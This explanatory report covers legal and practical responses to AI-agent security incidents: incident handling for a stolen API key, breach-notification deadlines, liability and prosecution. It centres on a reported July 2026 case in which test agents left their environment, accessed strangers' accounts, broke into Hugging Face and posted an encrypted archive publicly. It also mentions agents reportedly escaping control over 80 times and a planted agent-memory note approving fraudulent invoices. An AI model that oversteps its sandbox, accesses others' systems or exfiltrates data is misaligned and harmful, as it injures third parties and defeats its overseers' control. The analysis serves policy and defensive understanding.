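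The filters have probably become stricter since then. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards on its most advanced models because of their growing cyber capabilities. Stricter filters make trusted access schemes more important. In these schemes, a provider checks a defender's identity beforehand and relaxes the filters for that account. OpenAI started one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

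Trusted access seems the right compromise, but a business has to enrol before it needs the access, and a thief who takes over an enrolled account also gets the relaxed filters. Trusted access also doesn't solve the privacy problem, since evidence often contains working credentials and customers' data. Hugging Face kept all such data on its own machines by using GLM-5.2.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises testing a hosted model on real attack material before an incident and keeping a local model as well. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, also recommends using both, depending on the job. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models and so has some stake in the subject, but the advice is sensible. A small company that can't run a large model could hire an investigator who can. It could also give a hosted model only times, tool names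 and amounts, which contain no attack code for a filter to block.

### A weekend with a stolen key

Suppose a lettings agency with 50 staff uses a hosted agent that reads a shared mailbox, edits files in cloud storage and pays contractors' invoices of up to £500. One API key lets a program give the agent instructions. A thief starts using the key on Friday night, and the agency finds out on Monday.

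| Monday | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The bookkeeper asks who "Northgate Repairs" is. The agent paid it £460 three times over the weekend. |
| 09:10 | The IT manager finds 3,900 calls since 22:41 on Friday, from a network the agency doesn't use, and revokes the key. The bookkeeper rings the bank. |
| 09:20 | The calls continue under a second key, made at 01:15 on Saturday. The IT manager revokes that too, pauses the agent and confirms that the provider refuses both keys. |
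| 09:40 | The IT manager turns off automatic deletion and copies the logs of all four services, the agent's transcripts and its memory. |
| 10:30 | The list of what the key could reach grows, because nine other services send password-reset links to the mailbox. The mailbox also has a new rule that forwards mail to a stranger. The IT manager records the rule, deletes it and then resets the nine passwords. |
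| 12:00 | The mail log contains 14 messages telling tenants to pay rent into a new account. Staff start phoning the tenants. |
| 14:00 | The IT manager finds a nightly task that the thief created, and a note in the agent's memory: "Northgate invoices are pre-approved." Both go, after copying. |
| 15:30 | The file store lists 12 changed files. The agency restores ten from Friday's versions and repairs two by hand, because an employee had also edited them on Sunday. |
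| 17:00 | The agent restarts with a new key and permission only to read. Staff will pay invoices themselves for the rest of the week. |

The order of the steps at 10:30 matters because, if the IT manager had reset the passwords first, the forwarding rule would have sent the reset links to the thief.

By the evening the agency can sort its findings by how well the evidence supports them.

| Finding | Confidence | Why |
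|---|---|---|
| The agent made three payments, sent 14 messages and changed 12 files | Certain, for practical purposes | The bank, mail company and file store kept these records, and the agent couldn't edit them |
| One intruder used both keys | Probable | The network and software label match, but two thieves could share them |
| The key leaked in a code upload on Friday at 18:05 | Probable | The misuse began less than five hours later, but malware could also have taken the key |
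| The thief looked at tenants' identity documents | Probable | A transcript contains a search of that folder, but no independent record confirms it |
| Which documents the thief copied | Unknowable | The agency's file store logs changes but not reads |
| Whether anyone misused the key more than 30 days ago | Unknowable | The provider has deleted the older logs |

The agency can still estimate the maximum number of scans the thief downloaded. The identity folder holds 3,000 scans of about 2 megabytes each, and the file store's usage page shows 1.9 gigabytes of downloads over the weekend, so the thief can have downloaded at most about 950 scans of average size. Without a log of reads, the agency can't tell which scans were taken, so it has to treat all 3,000 tenants as possibly affected when it decides whom to notify.

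Hugging Face used network records in a similar way to rule out bulk copying from one of its internal databases. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs doesn't mean that no data left. In the agency's case, a thief could have taken a particular tenant's passport by copying only 2 megabytes.

### What can be undone

| Action | Can the business undo it? | What to do |
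|---|---|---|
| File changed | Usually, if an older version exists where the intruder couldn't reach it | Restore it, keeping a copy of the altered file as evidence |
| Payment made | Sometimes, if the money is still in the receiving account | Ring the bank before investigating further |
| Message sent | Rarely, once it has left the business | Contact the recipients before they act on it |
| Data copied | No | Find out whose it was; replace any credentials in it |

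The time available to undo a payment or message depends on what somebody else does next. British bank transfers usually arrive within seconds, so the agency's bank can only ask the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left. The false rent messages do no financial harm until a tenant pays. If the staff had waited until Wednesday, after finishing the investigation, to phone the tenants, more of them might have paid.

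Restoring files can also do harm. If the agency had rolled the whole store back to Friday, it would have lost the employee's work from Sunday. And if the thief had first changed files several weeks earlier, Friday's versions would have contained those changes.

A business can make copied credentials useless by replacing them, but it can't do this for any other kind of copied data, such as a tenant's date of birth. Deleting a copy the intruder has published prevents new downloads but doesn't affect earlier ones. In July, OpenAI's agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte test archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Anyone who saved the parts while they were online could still have them.

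## Who must be told, and how soon

The lettings agency has about three days to report the theft, even though it can't tell which of its 3,000 tenants' documents the thief copied. Other laws, each with its own deadline and recipient, apply to cloud companies, businesses listed on a US stock exchange and developers of leading AI models. Nearly all the deadlines run from when an organisation realises what has happened, so an organisation that isn't looking for breaches can report one very late and still meet those deadlines.

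### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a shop uses a hosted agent to answer its customers, normally the shop is the controller and the AI provider is the processor.

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without authorisation. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller can send an incomplete report and add details later. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too, "without undue delay". The processor must also tell the controller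 without undue delay, but the rules don't set a number of hours. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, so they bind the lettings agency.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of changes, both known as the Digital Omnibus. The one on AI became law in July 2026, but the one that would change the GDPR deadline is still a proposal. It would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high, as CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus* explains. Data protection authorities support both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

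The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want a national entry point for incident reports in each country, while the Commission wanted a single one for the whole EU. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that a split in the European Parliament's largest party group had paused work there. A business that has already changed its plans to a 96-hour deadline could therefore report a day late.

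### Cybersecurity incidents

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing. Many hosted AI services probably count as cloud computing. The directive generally doesn't cover shops unless they run a marketplace for other sellers.

Under Article 23, a covered organisation must send an early warning to the national cyber response team or authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within one month of that notification.

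A 2024 regulation defines which incidents are "significant" for cloud providers. An incident qualifies if, among other things, a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service. Read literally, this could include a thief reading one customer's files, though a provider could argue that its own service worked normally.

Software makers have also had reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act since September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). They must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

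### AI incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025).

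The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for an incident involving critical infrastructure.

As of December 2026, Article 73 probably doesn't yet oblige anyone to report. The 2026 amendments did not change the article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, like the log-keeping duties, according to the amending text on EUR-Lex. The amendments also changed who will receive some future reports. A company that makes both the general model and the high-risk system that uses it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general models.

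A different rule already applies to the most capable general models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that providers can choose to sign sets fixed deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

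### The two American rules

Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a material cyber incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

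California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

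A stolen customer account would almost never qualify as a critical safety incident, because the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, that counts only when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| Rule | Who must report | Starting point | Deadline | Recipient | Dates and changes |
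|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Awareness of a breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority | Unchanged; 96 hours proposed |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | A breach likely to cause high risk | Without undue delay | People affected | Unchanged |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor | Awareness of a breach | Without undue delay | Controller | Unchanged |
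| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered organisation | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month after the 72-hour report | National response team or authority | Deadlines unchanged; new entry points proposed |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Awareness of a serious incident | Two, ten or 15 days | National market surveillance authority; sometimes the AI Office | Little effect until December 2027 or August 2028 |
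| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Applies since August 2025; unchanged |
| SEC rule | Company listed in the US | The company's decision that the incident is material | Four business days | The public, through an SEC filing | Adopted in 2023 |
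| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Took effect in January 2026 |

### A shop with 4,000 exposed records

Suppose an online furniture shop in Belgium with 30 staff uses a hosted AI agent for customer support. On a Saturday night a thief signs in with an employee's stolen password and tells the agent to look up one customer after another. The agent reads 4,000 records with names, addresses, phone numbers and orders.

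| Time | What happens | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 22:00 | The agent reads the records | None yet, because neither company knows |
| Monday 09:00 | The provider's software flags the account | The provider should investigate promptly |
| Monday 15:00 | The provider confirms that an intruder has read personal data | The provider must tell the shop without undue delay |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The provider phones the shop | The shop's 72 hours begin |
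| Tuesday 15:00 | | The provider's early warning is due, if NIS2 applies and the incident is significant |
| Thursday 15:00 | | The provider's fuller NIS2 notification is due, on the same condition |
| Friday 10:00 | | The shop's report to the data protection authority is due |
| A month after the fuller notification | | The provider's final NIS2 report is due |

The shop probably has to report the breach to the authority, because a thief with names, phone numbers and recent orders can make convincing fraudulent calls. Whether it must also tell the 4,000 customers depends on how high it judges the risk. If the records contain passwords or bank details, it should tell them at once. If they contain only names and orders, it is less clear whether it must, but warning customers about fraudulent calls takes little effort and may prevent losses. Even if the shop decides not to report the breach,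 it has to keep a record of it.

The other rules probably don't apply. A furniture shop's support agent is not high-risk under the AI Act, and the provider would have a duty under Article 55 only if it also supplied one of the most capable models and this counted as a serious incident. A data breach might qualify as a violation of fundamental rights, but that seems unlikely when a thief used the agent much as anyone with the password could. The SEC rule would apply only if one of the companies were listed in the US and considered the incident material. SB 53 does not cover an incident like this.

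If the provider had phoned on Monday at 15:00, the shop's deadline would have been Thursday at 15:00. The provider waited 19 hours, which made the deadline later but also gave the thief more time to call customers. The shop could reduce this delay with a contract that requires the provider to notify it within a fixed number of hours.

Under the Commission's proposal, the shop's deadline would move to Saturday at 10:00. If the shop judged that the risk to customers wasn't high, it wouldn't have to tell the authority.

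In a real case of about the same size, criminals tricked staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their logins for Booking.com, a travel site, and used the hotels' accounts to see the data of 4,109 people. Booking.com had to report the breach even though the criminals had used valid accounts. The Dutch data protection authority found that the company knew of the breach on 13 January 2019 but reported it only on 7 February, 22 days late, and fined it €475,000.

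### When an organisation is "aware"

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats a controller as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Its guidelines allow a short investigation before the 72 hours start. The 2024 regulation on cloud and other digital providers takes nearly the same approach for NIS2. SB 53 refers to "discovering" an incident but doesn't define the word.

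The furniture shop's deadline falls 132 hours after the theft, because its 72 hours don't start until 60 hours have passed. If the provider had no monitoring and learned of the theft two months later from a customer's complaint, the authority might not hear of it until nine weeks after the theft, even though both companies had met every deadline. A provider that improves its monitoring discovers more incidents and so has more to report.

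Regulators have limited this a little. In 2020, Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 over a data breach. Twitter's US company, acting as processor, had assessed the incident as a possible data breach by 3 January 2019. Twitter's Irish company, the controller, learned of it on 7 January and reported it the next day. The authority decided that the Irish company should have known by 3 January, because it was responsible for having a process that worked. But the two companies belonged to the same group, and a small shop has much less control over a large AI provider. The Board's guidelines normally treat a controller as aware only once the processor has told it.

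A stricter rule would count the deadline from when an organisation should have noticed the breach. US health privacy rules do this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. This removes the advantage of not looking. However, no organisation can meet a deadline that passed before it noticed the breach, so the rule works mainly as a penalty imposed in hindsight. It might also push providers to read more of their customers' prompts to avoid accusations of carelessness.

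The alternative is to require monitoring directly. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and the Board takes this to include being able to detect breaches. The 2024 regulation is more specific and requires cloud providers to monitor and log activity on their systems to find incidents. So a provider that failed to notice a breach for a year might not miss any reporting deadline but still break the law. These requirements are hard to enforce, because an authority may never hear of an incident that nobody detected, or may not have the logs it needs to judge it.

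For AI providers, a duty to monitor seems the better main rule, because they can compare accounts across all their customers, which a small shop can't do. Authorities could also ask every reporting organisation for the date of the first unauthorised action and the date it became aware of the compromise. Comparing the two dates would show which providers are consistently slow to notice, at very little cost.

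### When nobody took personal data

Suppose a thief uses a stolen API key to run up $80,000 in model usage but reads no data. The GDPR doesn't apply, because the thief saw no personal data. NIS2 requires a covered provider to tell its customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents likely to disrupt its service, but one stolen key doesn't disrupt the service. NIS2 also requires the provider to warn customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat and advise them on protecting themselves. That could cover a campaign against many accounts, but it is a weak basis for demanding notice about one. No rule in the table clearly requires the provider to tell the customer, even if it knows that a thief is using the account.

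The main providers' 2025 contracts did little to fill this gap. Google promised to notify customers "promptly and without undue delay" of a breach of Google's own security that exposed their data. Amazon's AWS terms also covered only breaches of AWS's own security. If a thief logs in with a customer's key, both companies can say that their security worked. Microsoft's definition was wider and covered any breach of security that exposed customer data while Microsoft was processing it. None of the three set a deadline in hours. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to notify business customers of personal data breaches without undue delay, which the GDPR already requires of them.

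The narrower definitions can't reduce a provider's duty under the GDPR, which applies no matter whose security failed. In the furniture shop's case, Google or Amazon would still have to tell the shop that an intruder had read its customers' records. But if a thief used a business's account to read its source code or price list, the business would have only the contract to rely on, and the contract might not apply.

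Customers accepted a broader duty to notify providers than providers accepted to notify customers. Microsoft's terms required customers to report promptly any possible misuse of their accounts or credentials, and OpenAI's business terms required them to report unauthorised access. Neither company promised to tell customers about the same kinds of incident.

Providers often email customers about leaked keys, and they have an interest in doing so, since a customer who learns of a theft from the bill may refuse to pay it. But providers can stop sending these emails at any time, so a contractual promise is much more useful. After the July 2026 incident, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised businesses to ask suppliers whether their contracts require notice when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform reaches the business's own environment. A business with enough bargaining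 power could also ask for notice within 24 hours whenever the provider has good reason to believe that someone else has used the account, whether or not data was taken. The notice should include the credential's identifier, the times of use and the network addresses, so that the business can search its own logs. A small customer will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

### When an agent has used a stranger's account

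An operator whose agent breaks into strangers' accounts generally has no clear duty to tell them. The GDPR's breach rules apply to the controller and processor of the exposed data, and the operator of the intruding agent is normally neither. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller that obtains personal data from a source other than the person it describes to inform that person within a month. This might apply if the operator keeps names or email addresses that its agent took, but it wouldn't help the owner of a business account that contained no personal data.

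Under the AI laws, incident reports go to authorities. SB 53 keeps these reports out of California's public records. The state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymous, so the owner of a misused account could not recognise the incident in them.

The AI Act may not have required even a report to the AI Office about OpenAI's agents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Lowenstein Sandler describes the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release". OpenAI could also argue that no listed harm had occurred, though the code of practice mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. Nobody had died or been injured, so a duty to report under SB 53 would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

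OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and by 28 July it was notifying the owners of other services. If a law had required it to tell them within 72 hours, any dispute would have been about when the 72 hours began. OpenAI's technical report dates the discovery of the link between its agents and the intrusion to 20 July, but Lowenstein Sandler writes that staff found evidence in system logs on the weekend of 18 July. Under a test of reasonable diligence, the period might have started on 16 July, because Hugging Face's notice that day described an intrusion by an AI agent and OpenAI's staff already knew that its test agents had misused Artifactory.

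There are two fair objections to a legal duty of this kind. The first is that the operator may have only a token and no idea who owns it. The service that issued the token can usually identify the owner, so the operator could notify the service and require it to pass the message on. The second is that telling the owner means admitting to unauthorised access, which may also affect who pays for the damage. But an operator that fears those consequences is unlikely to volunteer the information, which is a reason to make the duty explicit. Until the owner is told, they may leave the token in use, and anyone else who has found it can use it too.

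## Who answers for the damage

An operator that admits its agent used somebody's account may be admitting that it owes that person money. Someone has to pay the provider for whatever the intruder used. Outsiders, such as tenants who sent their rent to a thief, may want compensation, and a prosecutor or regulator may want to punish someone. Different people can easily be responsible for each of these. If a thief runs up $10,000 in model usage on the bicycle shop's key and sends scam emails to strangers, the shop usually owes the provider the $10,000. It probably owes the strangers nothing unless it was careless, and only the thief has committed a crime.

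### Who pays the provider's bill

Under the main providers' 2025 contracts, the customer generally paid for stolen usage. Amazon's AWS agreement made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS had caused it by breaking the agreement. OpenAI's business terms and Google Cloud's terms also made customers responsible for the use of their accounts. None of the three promised a refund after a theft, and OpenAI's prepaid credit was non-refundable. Providers sometimes cancel charges, and AWS considered requests case by case, usually after the customer had secured the account. A customer should keep a copy of the terms in force at the time of the theft.

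A customer who blames the provider also faces a liability cap. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS each capped their liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. For a business that spends $3,000 a month, the cap is $36,000, even if the provider's mistake cost the business $500,000. These caps generally didn't limit the fees the customer owed.

The law treats cardholders much better. In the United States, someone whose credit card is stolen owes at most $50 for the thief's purchases, and the card company has to prove that a disputed purchase was authorised. The limit is usually €50 in the EU and £35 in Britain, but it doesn't protect cardholders who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and larger businesses can agree to give it up. The developer whose Gemini charges reached $82,314 in two days would have owed at most $50 under the American rule if a thief had run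 them up with a stolen credit card. The cap doesn't apply to an AI provider's bill just because the customer pays it by credit card, since the thief misused the key, not the card, and the customer had agreed to let the provider charge the card.

There are good reasons to make providers bear more of the loss. They can compare all their accounts, and they decide whether a new key starts with a spending limit. A theft also costs the provider less than it costs the customer, and a provider that collects the full bill profits from the theft, which gives it less incentive to prevent the next one. If running a model costs 40% of its price, the provider spends $40,000 to serve $100,000 of stolen usage and makes $60,000 if the customer pays in full.

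However, the customer chooses where to keep the key and what it permits, and no provider can stop an employee from pasting a key into public code. A customer who never had to pay would have less reason to be careful. Some customers would also run a large job and then claim their key was stolen, and the provider would find that hard to disprove.

No court seems to have decided who pays for stolen AI usage. The closest earlier cases involve telephones. In 1993 a federal court in Maryland made the car-maintenance chain Jiffy Lube pay AT&T for calls that hackers had placed through its switchboard. The court treated securing the switchboard as the customer's responsibility, much as AI providers' contracts make customers responsible for securing their API keys.

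American banking law offers a better model. A bank can leave a business customer with the loss from a fraudulent transfer if the bank offered commercially reasonable security and followed it. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves with valid credentials moved about $589,000 out of a builder's account. The bank's software flagged the transfers as high risk, but nobody acted on the flags, and the appeals court found the bank's security unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer had turned down a setting that required a second employee to approve each transfer, and another appeals court left the customer with the $440,000 loss.

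For AI accounts, this would mean a provider could collect for stolen usage only if it had offered a working hard limit and acted on its own warnings. A customer who kept a default limit of $5,000 a day would lose at most that much each day, while one who removed the limit would take on the rest of the risk. This seems fairer than a $50 cap or the current contracts, though providers would have to build limits that work within minutes.

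### What outsiders can claim

Outsiders have no contract with the account holder, so they usually have to prove negligence. This means showing that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, fell short of it and thereby caused their loss. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A precaution is worth taking when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose the bicycle shop could add a sign-in to its open "try our repair assistant" page for £200. If the open page has a 5% chance of causing £20,000 of harm to strangers, the expected harm is £1,000, and leaving the page open looks careless.

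Courts don't calculate this literally, and a claimant faces other obstacles. Many courts in the United States and England refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, the usual kind in these cases. The defendant will also say that the thief's crime caused the damage. Neither obstacle always defeats a claim. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees to sue the hospital group UPMC for financial losses after criminals stole their data, because the group had allegedly stored it without adequate security.

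People whose personal data leaked can get compensation more easily in the EU, where the GDPR lets them claim it from the business responsible, including for distress. After hackers took data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, and that people's well-founded fear that their data would be misused could count as damage.

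### When the agent did it by itself

An employer usually pays for harm an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a private vendetta rather than doing his job.

An operator would have a weak case for comparing its agent to that employee, because an AI agent has no private life in which to pursue a vendetta, and the operator chose its task, tools and training. The agent also isn't a legal person, so a court can't simply make it pay in the operator's place. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that an airline's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case was a small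 claim about a refund, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault. In a case about an escaped agent, defendants will therefore probably argue that nobody could have expected the agent to cause the harm.

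### Product liability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. American courts have often refused to treat software as a product, but this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the product was defective.

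The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the doubt by defining software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

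Two of the directive's rules matter for misused accounts. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the safety requirements that apply to it, including those on cybersecurity. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability because an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for business don't count, and neither does financial loss by itself. If a hijacked agent wiped someone's family photos, they could claim. The bicycle shop couldn't claim for its model bill, and Hugging Face couldn't have claimed for rebuilding its servers. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

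### Punishment when nobody chose the target

A person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The firm adds that the law is less clear when an agent departs from its instructions. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that hacking law assumes a human who intended the break-in. No human at OpenAI appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target in July, and the agents can't be defendants.

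Schneier on Security asks how OpenAI's case differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the internet and crashed far more computers than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the statute did not require intent to cause damage. The cases differ on intent to gain access, since Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI set its agents a hacking test inside what was supposed to be a closed environment.

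A reader replying to the same post suggested that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, or consciously ignoring a serious risk. That may well be right, but the CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage still requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the Act and raises the question of when negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

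A prosecutor could try to show "wilful blindness", which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. The US Supreme Court defined it in 2011 as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the June port sweep before letting the test run continue, so they had not tried to avoid finding out.

Lawmakers could extend the offence. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to bring "AI agent operators" under the CFAA. A broad recklessness offence would worry people who test dangerous models for safety, because they always know some risk exists. Lawmakers could limit the offence to operators who ignored a specific warning or switched off a standard safeguard.

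Another option is to punish the company for failing to prevent the harm. A company can usually commit a crime only through a person who works for it, so if no person intended the harm, the company lacks intent too. Since September 2025, though, Britain has held large organisations criminally liable when an employee or other associate commits fraud for their benefit, unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. This offence wouldn't cover fraud by an AI agent, because it requires a person to have committed the fraud. A similar offence written for AI agents would depend on the company's precautions instead of anyone's intentions.

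Regulatory fines already avoid most of the problem. In the EU, fines for inadequate security under the GDPR can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% for breaking their duties under the AI Act. Both kinds of fine require at least negligence, but not intent. Their main weakness is that a regulator can fine a company only for breaking a legal duty.

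### Lawsuits and inquiries so far

No court had ruled on liability for the July incident by early December 2026, and no party had announced a settlement. Mills reported on 13 October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face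 Breach*, 2026).

LASST relies on AB 316, but that law only removes a defence, and LASST still has to prove knowledge. The case could therefore depend on whether an agent's knowledge counts as the company's. Some agents wrote that their conduct was out of scope and unethical, which would be a serious problem for OpenAI if employees had written it. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known, not at the program. That approach would help OpenAI, but the court stressed that the trading program always gave the same output for the same input, which isn't true of AI agents.

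LASST also has to show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it ruled that a medical association could sue the insurer Aetna under the same unfair competition law because its staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policy. The law doesn't give private claimants damages, which is probably one reason LASST isn't asking for any.

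California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with the rights of the community at large). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

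OpenAI's reply has some truth. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. But a common failing can still be negligent, and Bonta's case rests largely on warnings that OpenAI itself received.

The fine for unfair competition is up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for every Californian who read a misleading statement about safety, the total could be enormous. The injunction and the claim for profits probably matter more than the fine.

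Other inquiries are less advanced. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion, including material on other accounts the agents had used. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) quotes their letter. Australia is investigating a separate intrusion in June, when an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a government health statistics site. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the government had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

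### The five parties in July 2026

| Party | Provider's bill | Claims by outsiders | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the agents' operator | Could have to repay what its agents used on other people's accounts | By far the most exposed | Civil penalties possible; a hacking conviction unlikely |
| Modal, the host | Could cancel its customer's charges | Weak | Unlikely |
| Modal's customer with the open endpoint | Probably owed Modal for the agents' usage | Possible, but untested | Unlikely |
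| Holders of exposed credentials | Probably owed any charges on their accounts | Very weak | Unlikely |
| Hugging Face, the breached hub | Paid for its own recovery | Possible claims by customers whose data the agents reached | A data protection fine, if its security was inadequate |

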